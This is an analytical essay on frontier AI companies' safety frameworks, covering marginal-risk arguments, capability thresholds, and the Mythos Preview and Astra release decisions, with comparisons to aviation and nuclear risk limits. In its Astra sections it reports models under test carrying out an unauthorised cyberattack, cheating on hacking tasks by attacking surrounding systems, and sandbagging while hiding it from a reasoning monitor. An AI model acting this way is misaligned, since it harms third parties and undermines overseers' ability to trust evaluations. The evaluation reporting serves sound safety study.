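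The old policy also used marginal risk in one of its ordinary tests. To meet the ASL-3 standard for deployment, Anthropic had to show that attackers were very unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increased their abilities "relative to other available tools". In its current policy, Anthropic describes the old one as a promise about absolute risk "without regard to" what other developers did. Many people understood the promise that way, but this description is slightly stronger than what Anthropic had written.

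### What changed in version 3.0

The version of 24 February 2026 no longer contains the promise to keep risks below acceptable levels or the steps for a pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will try to get the recommendations adopted through example, research and lobbying, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

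Protection against theft shows the difference. Under the old policy, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research would have required security capable of stopping state-level thieves. Anthropic now recommends roughly that level of security to the industry, but its own plan at that threshold is to pursue ambitious security research, log all its critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the results. Anthropic weakened its commitment to stronger safeguards in the future, though Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any already in place.

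They also say the new policy reverses the old one's starting point. The old policy began with strong safeguards and let Anthropic relax them if rivals did not have similar ones. The new policy begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. In theory, both policies could lead to the same safeguards. In practice, when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which is probably most of the time, the new policy leaves weaker safeguards in place than the old one did.

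Anthropic set out its commitments about competitors in an appendix, which has been part of the policy since version 3.0. They mainly concern models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. More generally, when a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

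None of these commitments covers a close race against careless competitors, the situation that prompted the revision. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, and in April 2026 it amended the policy to make clear that it might do so.

The policy does restrict how Anthropic may use marginal risk. Each risk report must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small. If it finds that the industry's models pose a high risk and justifies going ahead partly because its own share is limited, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays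 a major role, the report needs explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about changes to the policy, as well as approval from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. But Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high, so an optimistic assessment would let it skip the whole procedure.

### The collective-action argument

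Anthropic justifies the change with an argument that has roughly these steps:

1. The overall risk of catastrophe depends on what several AI developers do, and this overall risk is what matters to society.
2. If one developer paused to build safeguards, others might carry on training and releasing models without strong ones.
3. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the developer that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
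4. The result could be a more dangerous world than if the careful developer had continued.
5. A careful developer should therefore not promise to pause regardless of what others do.

Anthropic claims only that this situation is likely enough to prepare for, not that it has arisen. The first step is hard to dispute. The second is a prediction about rivals, and it could fail if a pause changed their behaviour. The third depends heavily on how much safety research the careful developer does, whether that research requires a frontier model, and whether others would use the results. A company has an obvious interest in thinking well of its own contribution. It also has to subtract the harm it does by continuing to compete, since each strong release gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

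Even if every step of the argument is right, it justifies avoiding only pauses that would make a company lose its place at the frontier, not matching rivals in general. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens costs some money and annoys some customers, but it doesn't end a company's safety research. Anthropic accepts this distinction in practice, since it keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.

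When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons. One was that its capability thresholds were ambiguous in practice. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

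The second reason was the political climate, which had turned towards competitiveness and growth and away from regulation. The third was that a company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made its later safety levels easy to meet by defining them loosely, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

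### Criticisms and replies

Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively to the revision at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. The old promise made such a release embarrassing and might have drawn in regulators. A pause would also have credibly signaled that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and it could have pushed others to act. A report in which Anthropic finds the risk too high and then justifies the release is unlikely to have the same effect.

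This objection challenges the second step of Anthropic's argument, because it assumes a pause could influence rivals' behaviour. Anthropic's account of its ambiguous tests partly answers it. A company that stops because it can't rule out a danger has little evidence to show a sceptical government, and people may not believe it the next time. A pause after clear evidence of danger would be far more persuasive. The old promise covered both cases, so this reply is a stronger argument against an automatic pause than against ever promising to pause.

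Williams and Freund worry less about the lost promise than some critics do, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would keep it. They see three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, but then it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but then it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. They also report another justification for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause.

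The objection about damage to trust is harder to answer. Many people took the pause commitment to be binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for failing to correct them. Those people may reasonably wonder how long the new commitments will last. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they may also weaken their promises without adding anything like Anthropic's risk reports.

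Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Neither promise would make it lose the race to its competitors. They also object that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and grades its own progress, because the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

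Their most pointed criticism, made in March 2026, uses Anthropic's own reasoning: if competition keeps any company from being careful alone, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind everyone. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which proposes that governments require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators, disclose results and incidents, and answer to the government. The draft federal bill reported in October went further, since it would let a court stop a release. These proposals answer some of the criticism, though a company gives up much less by proposing rules than by pausing.

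### How small increases add up

Under a limit on marginal risk, total risk can keep rising even if every company is honest, follows the rule and estimates risk correctly. Suppose each new model may increase the risk at the time of its release by up to 20%. If five models in a row use the full allowance and nothing else changes, the risk grows to 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times its original level. A yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000 before the first release would be about 1 in 400 after the fifth.

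| Releases so far | Each adds 20% of the prevailing risk | Each adds 20% of the original risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 2.00 |

Under the moving baseline, the amount of risk each new model may add grows with the total risk. The fifth model may add about 41% of the original risk, twice as much as the first. If each release added the maximum, the total after ten releases would be about 6.2 times the original.

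A fixed baseline slows this growth but doesn't stop it, as the last column shows. Only a shared limit on all five models would stop it. If that limit were 20%, and each model added the same percentage, each could add only about 3.7%. Companies have little practice at tracking such a total. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' frameworks often don't explain how to combine the separate risks of even a single model.

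Google's framework gives a public model from another company as its example of a relevant comparison. This offers a small protection, because Google would not normally justify a new model by comparing it with its own previous one. But two companies can still raise the risk step by step by taking turns. The first releases a somewhat more dangerous model, the second takes that model as its baseline and adds a little more risk, and the first then compares its next model with the second's.

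The factor of 2.5 is what the rule permits, not a forecast. Many releases would add much less than 20%, and a model that only matches an existing one might add almost nothing. Better vaccines and software repairs could also lower the total risk between releases. But a company that counts those improvements in the baseline may cancel out their benefit by releasing a more dangerous model.

### When withholding a model prevents little harm

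The case for using marginal risk is strongest when an equally capable model is already available to everyone. Imagine that 1,000 people a year ask a rival's model for help with a weapon, and its weak safeguards let 1 in 20 requests through, so 50 people get help. A second company has an equally capable model whose safeguards let through 1 in 1,000. Suppose releasing it would attract 100 dangerous requests a year from people who would not have used the rival's model. On average, it would help 0.1 more people a year. Withholding the model would prevent that small increase but not the other 50 cases, and doctors, programmers and people who defend computer networks would lose a useful tool.

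The release could even reduce the harm. If 400 of the 1,000 people switched to the better-protected model, the expected number who got help would fall from 50 to about 30. This is probably too hopeful, because anyone determined to build a weapon has good reason to stay with the rival's model. But if the company counted the total risk against an absolute limit that ignored the rival's model, the limit would forbid the release whether or not it reduced the harm.

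This reasoning holds only if the existing model really matches the new one. A rival's model may equal the new one on a public test and still be worse at the laboratory problems that matter, or too expensive for most attackers. The match may also be temporary. A company that runs its model on its own servers can later repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. An argument from marginal risk is therefore easier to defend when the existing model has downloadable weights.

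The marginal-risk argument is also much easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. An attacker who already has one capable assistant gains little from another, but a model that might sabotage its developer's work is no safer because a competitor has one too, since each is a separate source of danger. Google's framework fits this distinction. It lists other public models as a consideration when judging safeguards against misuse, but not when judging safeguards against models that act on their own. A company releasing the most capable model in the world also can't rely on the argument for abilities that no rival has matched yet.

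## Capability thresholds and how companies have applied them

Companies take rivals into account mainly after deciding that their own model is dangerous, and they base that decision on capability thresholds. The wording of these thresholds varies a good deal between companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI took similar precautions in 2025 and 2026.

### From accepted risk to a decision

In principle, a company could derive a capability threshold from the risk it accepts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it will accept an added 1 in 1,000 chance a year that someone uses its model in a successful biological attack. Its threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and how, assumes that 200 people with basic scientific training would try each year. The AI model can then raise each person's chance of success by at most about 1 in 200,000 (0.001 ÷ 200) without exceeding that limit. The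 capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model would give that much help. The company also needs a test for that ability and a rule for what to do when a model has it. The threshold depends heavily on the threat model, since assuming 2,000 people instead of 200 would cut the permitted increase to a tenth.

In practice, companies start in the middle of this chain. OpenAI identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then describes the abilities that would "meaningfully" increase the risk, without first stating how much risk it accepts. Google reverses the first step by using its capability thresholds to define acceptable risk. It deems whatever risk remains acceptable if a model reaches none of them.

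Testing requires further judgements, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates. OpenAI assumes that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a biological weapon, so it tests how well a model can explain why experiments fail. One test has 322 virology questions and an "indicative threshold" of 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. Astra scored 56%. Experts are a sensible comparison, but the score doesn't measure how much the model would increase a novice's chance of success.

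Whether a model exceeds a threshold can also depend on how refusals are scored. On another of the four tests, which had an indicative threshold of 80%, Astra refused many questions. It scored 63% with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with them counted as right. OpenAI counts them as right because a model may know the answer to a question it refuses. Astra therefore exceeded three of the four indicative thresholds, but it would have exceeded only two if refusals had counted as wrong.

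At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. Google adds an early-warning "alert threshold" to flag a model that might reach a capability level before its next full assessment. If Google decides the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. That makes sense when a test has proved too easy, but it also lets Google loosen a threshold that gave a correct warning.

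### Thresholds for cyberattacks

In the cyber thresholds, a zero-day is a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system is one with extra defences against attack.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Strong safeguards against misuse before release, and against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
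| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity, unaided, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | An acceptable residual risk before external release, supported by a safety case, and adequate security |
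| Anthropic, July 2026 | No separate cyber threshold | No requirement specific to cyberattacks |

OpenAI describes abilities that can be tested on real software, although testers must still decide how many systems count as "many". Google describes an amount of harm compared with a world without generative AI, which also depends on how many criminals would use the model and how well their targets are defended. A model that finds no zero-days but helps thousands of criminals hold hospitals to ransom could reach Google's level without coming near OpenAI's Critical level.

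Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest controls. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier for risks that are significant but not severe, though not for cyberattacks.

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that cyber operations "require significant investigation", according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the company's policy from that year. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, most recently in July 2026, but its table of thresholds still has no row for cyberattacks.

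### Thresholds for automated AI research

All three companies worry that AI could speed up AI research so much that new dangers would appear faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic's threshold is met when AI progress is twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI. OpenAI's Critical level is met when a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Google's lower level is met when progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but Google doesn't specify how large the acceleration must be.

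An example from each company makes these rates easier to compare. Anthropic's example assumes that computing power and better methods together ordinarily produce a ninefold gain each year. OpenAI's example cuts the time between its o1 and o3 models to four weeks, which implies that it would otherwise have been about twenty weeks.

| Threshold | Years of ordinary progress in one year | Yearly gain, in Anthropic's example | Model generations a year, in OpenAI's example |
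|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress | 1 | 9-fold | 2.6 |
| Google, if "substantially" means 50% faster | 1.5 | 27-fold | 3.9 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 81-fold | 5.2 |
| OpenAI, Critical | 5 | About 59,000-fold | 13 |

If AI tripled the rate of progress, it would probably cross Anthropic's threshold but would not meet OpenAI's speed test. The gap may be smaller than the table suggests because the baselines differ. OpenAI uses the rate of progress in 2024, while Anthropic uses the fastest progress it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI, or the rate it would otherwise expect, if that is higher. If progress in 2024 was only half as fast as Anthropic's baseline, OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would be 2.5 times that baseline.

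A model can also reach the thresholds by replacing researchers. Anthropic's threshold requires a model that can replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at up to five times the cost. Google's higher level requires one that can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at roughly comparable cost. A system that did the work of a $10 million team for $40 million would be cheap enough for Anthropic's threshold but probably not for Google's. OpenAI's threshold can also be met by a "superhuman research-scientist agent".

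The thresholds also differ in timing. Google's lower level applies to a model that "has been used" to accelerate progress, so a model can't reach it until the acceleration has begun. OpenAI calls its speed test a lagging indicator and the superhuman agent a leading one. Anthropic counts both expected and observed acceleration.

Anthropic has had particular trouble wording its threshold. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April 2026, Anthropic explained that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and specified the rate. In July it addressed the case where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall rate stays constant or falls. For example, if progress without AI slowed to half its former rate and AI brought it back up to that rate, Anthropic would not consider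 the threshold crossed, because it is trying to detect the start of runaway acceleration. That is a reasonable aim, but the company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold.

### What counts as meaningful help

The biological thresholds mostly concern uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm. To reach OpenAI's High level, a model must provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices compared with the tools of 2021. To reach Anthropic's corresponding threshold, it must be able to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but neither phrase includes a numerical cutoff.

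Suppose that 2 of every 1,000 novices could make a known biological weapon with older tools, and 6 could do so with a new model. The model triples their chance of success but raises it by only 0.4 percentage points, so the increase can seem large or small depending on the measure. The number of extra weapons also depends on how many people try. Ten novices would produce an average of 0.04 extra weapons, and 10,000 would produce 40. Google's threshold comes closest to including this calculation because it refers to expected harm, but it gives no figure for "severe scale".

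The companies also describe somewhat different people and tasks. OpenAI refers to novices with a basic relevant technical background, Anthropic to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and Google to people or groups with low to medium resources. OpenAI's threshold concerns creating a threat, while Anthropic's concerns obtaining and deploying a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. A model that could teach a student to grow a pathogen but not to spread it might cross only OpenAI's threshold.

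Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons has changed as well. In April 2026, a model had to be able to help cause damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since May, the threshold has covered weapons whose consequences could be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but the model must also be able to stand in for a scarce, world-leading specialist. It isn't clear whether the new threshold is easier to reach, because it requires less harm but a more specific ability.

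### When a company can't tell

Even a precisely worded threshold needs a standard of proof. If the evidence suggests a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a company that acts only when tests show the ability would probably do nothing, while one that acts when it can't rule it out would add safeguards.

The better choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, L the expected loss from leaving it unprotected if it does, and C the cost of unnecessary safeguards if it doesn't. Safeguards are worth adding when the expected loss from doing nothing is larger:

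p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + L)

If leaving a dangerous model unprotected would do 19 times as much harm as protecting a harmless one, a 5% probability that the model is dangerous is enough to justify safeguards. Waiting for 95% would make sense only if unnecessary safeguards did 19 times as much harm as missing ones. A filter that does little harm if it proves unnecessary therefore requires much weaker evidence than a long halt to development.

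Companies don't apply one standard consistently. Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from every threshold. But in February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research while admitting that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". As a precaution, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, but it did not adopt everything the threshold would have required.

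OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not specify how sure the company must be that a model has crossed a threshold. A critic's post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, similarly found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the company's safeguards against misuse. One of Google's thresholds does account for uncertainty. A model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness when Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control.

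### Biological safeguards in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model crossed the biological weapons threshold, though it had not confirmed this. OpenAI took a similar approach in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definite evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), in June 2025, as its models approached the High level, the company had set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts.

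That same May, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its safeguards had to withstand. The ASL-3 security standard had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, and Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. It reasoned that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards on many different requests) than from theft. The argument is plausible, but the change meant that a model could meet the standard with less protection than before, even though the capability threshold stayed the same.

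Google reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An alert calls for closer study and a response plan, but does not mean the model has reached the capability level itself. That month, xAI chose a different kind of limit, a cap of 1 in 20 on dangerous answers, which it could apply without determining how much a novice could achieve.

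Anthropic and OpenAI thus applied similar thresholds and the same standard of proof, and their decisions do not indicate different risk tolerances. Google differed at least partly in wording, because its framework has a separate name for a model that may be close to a threshold. The evidence also differed, since each company tested its own model. None of the companies had stated an acceptable probability of an attack, so it is impossible to tell whether any of them would have accepted more risk than the others.

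This doubt continued into 2026. In September, OpenAI was still treating a new model, Astra, as High in biology "precautionarily", and it thought laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion. Two of the three tests that Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative. In April, Anthropic also found it hard to be confident whether its newest model had crossed the company's threshold for known biological weapons, but it pointed out that the answer mattered less to its overall risk assessment because strong safeguards were already in place.

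### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

That newest model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It could find and exploit zero-day flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to a few partners, for defensive work. In the system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, Anthropic wrote that its decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

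The policy had no cyber threshold, and Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks overall remained low. Anthropic therefore based its strictest release decision of the period on a judgement outside its main safety framework. Under OpenAI's wording, the same abilities might have made the model Critical, depending on how many hardened systems it could break into and how severe the flaws were.

Before releasing an early version of Mythos Preview to its own staff in February, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, the first time it had arranged such a review. Anthropic then concluded, "with less confidence than for any prior model", that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The model's abilities had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed the gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research.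 Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the tests with objective scores, so Anthropic relied more on noisy trends and its employees' impressions.

*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* accuses the company of not publishing its analysis of the model's risks when its policy required it. The dispute is partly about when Anthropic had "publicly deployed" a model that only selected partners could use. The policy's wording can therefore affect when outsiders see the evidence, even if it doesn't affect who receives the model.

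In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 for approved users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying model, but their safeguards differ. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* explains that when Fable 5's filters detect a prompt about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and accepted that the filters would catch some harmless requests.

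According to Anthropic, the change between April and June was in the evidence that its safeguards worked. The difference from OpenAI was in wording, since only OpenAI had a cyber threshold. Neither decision shows how much cyber risk Anthropic would tolerate, because the company did not define "sufficient" safeguards.

### Astra and OpenAI's Critical level

On 7 August 2026, four months after Anthropic's cyber decision, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had concluded this the night before from early test results and expert assessments. It tightened security around the model, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time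 a leading company had publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Astra results and a cyberattack as reasons for slowing down. In July, other OpenAI models under test had planned and carried out the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. The paper also reports that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, and that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It is unclear from this how much OpenAI would have paused for the threshold alone.

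By 1 September, OpenAI had moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding that Astra met the Critical threshold, which it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026). In one assessment, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without giving it ideas or guidance. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours against the official release. In a separate assessment, it took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

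The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on *fully* hardened targets. Its results and OpenAI's can both be right if "hardened" covers a range of defences. The finding still depended partly on OpenAI's judgement that its own successes amounted to "many" critical systems, or that Astra met the other half of the definition. This was a cautious reading, since a Critical rating brought stricter requirements.

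The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 18 August it still described the update as a future step. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before announcing the Critical finding. Whether OpenAI followed the rule depends on whether the wording requires a halt as soon as a company can't rule out the capability, and whether it counts the new controls as meeting a Critical standard.

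OpenAI released Astra on 3 September on the grounds that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The safeguards had to address both people misusing the model and the model attacking systems on its own. In misuse tests using requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for Sol. Separate monitors could block harmful answers when the model did not refuse, and OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to selected testers at first. Four outside teams found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and worked to fix them.

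To test for unauthorised attacks, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left open a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, as in the Hugging Face incident. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but the test simulates one kind of failure that OpenAI already knew about. The company acknowledges that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

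The difference between August and September came from the evidence, since the wording of the threshold had not changed. The decision to release is harder to classify. OpenAI had better safeguards and had tested them more, but it didn't say how often they could fail before the risk became unacceptable, so we can't tell how much risk it would tolerate. We can't infer this from a comparison with Anthropic either. Both companies released a guarded model to the public and reserved the strongest cyber abilities for approved users. Anthropic did so about two months after its restricted release, and OpenAI did so 27 days after its first warning, but their models and safeguards were different.

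OpenAI also found that Astra had not crossed its Critical threshold in biology or its High threshold for AI self-improvement. In one self-improvement test, Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which was below the indicative threshold. Such findings assume that the model is trying to do well. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, this experiment is not evidence that it held back in other tests, but it does make a low score weaker evidence of a missing ability than it was for Sol.

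## How other fields turned shared phrases into numbers

Regulators and diplomats in older fields also began with phrases as open-ended as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" and later put numbers to them. The numbers changed what people disagreed about but did not end the disagreements.

| Field | Phrase | Figure | Who set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable" | About 1 in a billion per flight hour, for each type of failure | British regulators, for Concorde; US regulators followed in 1982 |
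| US nuclear power | "No significant additional risk" to individuals | 0.1% of the risks people already face | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1986 |
| British workplaces | "Tolerable" risk | For the public, an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and a lower limit of 1 in a million | The Health and Safety Executive, 1988 |
| Climate | No "dangerous" interference with the climate | 2°C of warming, later "well below" 2°C | Governments, 2010 and 2015 |

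### Aviation's one in a billion

American rules for large airliners sort failures by their effects. A catastrophic failure, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people, must be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines this as an average probability on the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour, or less. A "hazardous" failure, which might kill a few people, is allowed to be a hundred times as likely.

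The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that 10% of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. All such faults together should therefore cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible fault to check this total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an airliner had at most 100 types of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share:

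1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in an aviation trade magazine, starts from a different rate, about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. That would give four system-related accidents per 10 million hours, which regulators tightened to one to make aviation safer. In both accounts the number began as the accident rate of the time, rounded and divided up, and was not derived from how much risk passengers were willing to accept.

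Suppose a fleet flies 50 million hours a year, and one type of catastrophic failure is exactly at the limit:

50,000,000 hours × 1 in 1,000,000,000 = 0.05 failures a year

That is one every 20 years on average, with a 63% chance of at least one in any 20-year period. The FAA may accept a calculated figure up to three times the limit, which would mean one about every seven years. If the aircraft had 100 types of catastrophic failure, all exactly at the limit, the fleet would have five a year. The limit applies to each hour, so a fleet twice as large could have twice as many accidents without breaching it. The FAA does not treat the figure as a target for the accident rate. It has kept the figure since the Concorde programme because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

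No manufacturer can test a design for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers combine the failure rates of parts. If a main system fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its backup has already failed unnoticed, both will be out of action about once in a billion hours. This calculation works only if the failures are independent. A fire or a burst tyre could disable both systems at once, so manufacturers have to search for such common causes.

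The FAA also requires more than meeting the numerical limit. It almost never allows a single failure to have catastrophic results, however unlikely the failure is. A calculation that meets the limit counts as some evidence of safety but may not be enough, and the FAA does not accept it if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Much of the debate is therefore now about the assumptions behind the calculation. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots or mechanics. A manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly if a warning is recognisable and the workload is reasonable. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, pilots did not react as Boeing had assumed. Congress then told the FAA to make manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times more clearly. The 2024 guide implements that instruction.

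Engineers can't test every state that complex software might enter, so for such software the FAA relies largely on "development assurance", a disciplined process for writing and checking requirements and verifying the design against them. The FAA also exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the probability rule and requires particular design features instead, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds.

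### A thousandth of existing risk

In 1954 Congress required American nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" to the public and left regulators to decide what that meant. For two decades they relied on cautious design rules, because they had no method for estimating a reactor's overall risk. A government study introduced one in 1975. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a panel of expert advisers urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set numerical safety goals.

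This took seven years. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes the advisers' trial proposal, rival schemes from industry, two workshops that included public interest groups, a draft for public comment and a two-year trial. An industry group had suggested that a plant should raise a neighbour's annual risk of death by no more than 1 in 100,000. In the two-year trial, the goals were generally consistent with past regulatory decisions, though the result depended on how officials applied the goals and treated uncertainty.

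The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's final 1986 policy said that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants, and it defined this with two numerical limits. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Industry guidance for newer reactor designs translates these limits into annual risks of about 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

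The commission justified 0.1% by arguing that a risk so small would give people near a plant no special reason for concern. It admitted that a somewhat larger risk would not necessarily be significant, and many in the industry had thought 1% more appropriate. The commission chose the percentage by judgement, without a calculation like the one for Concorde.

The draft had averaged cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, 25 times the area used in the final version. Including so many distant residents would have hidden a higher risk close to the plant. The final version still limits only the risk to each person, so a plant with a million neighbours may cause a thousand times as many expected deaths as one with a thousand neighbours and meet the same goal.

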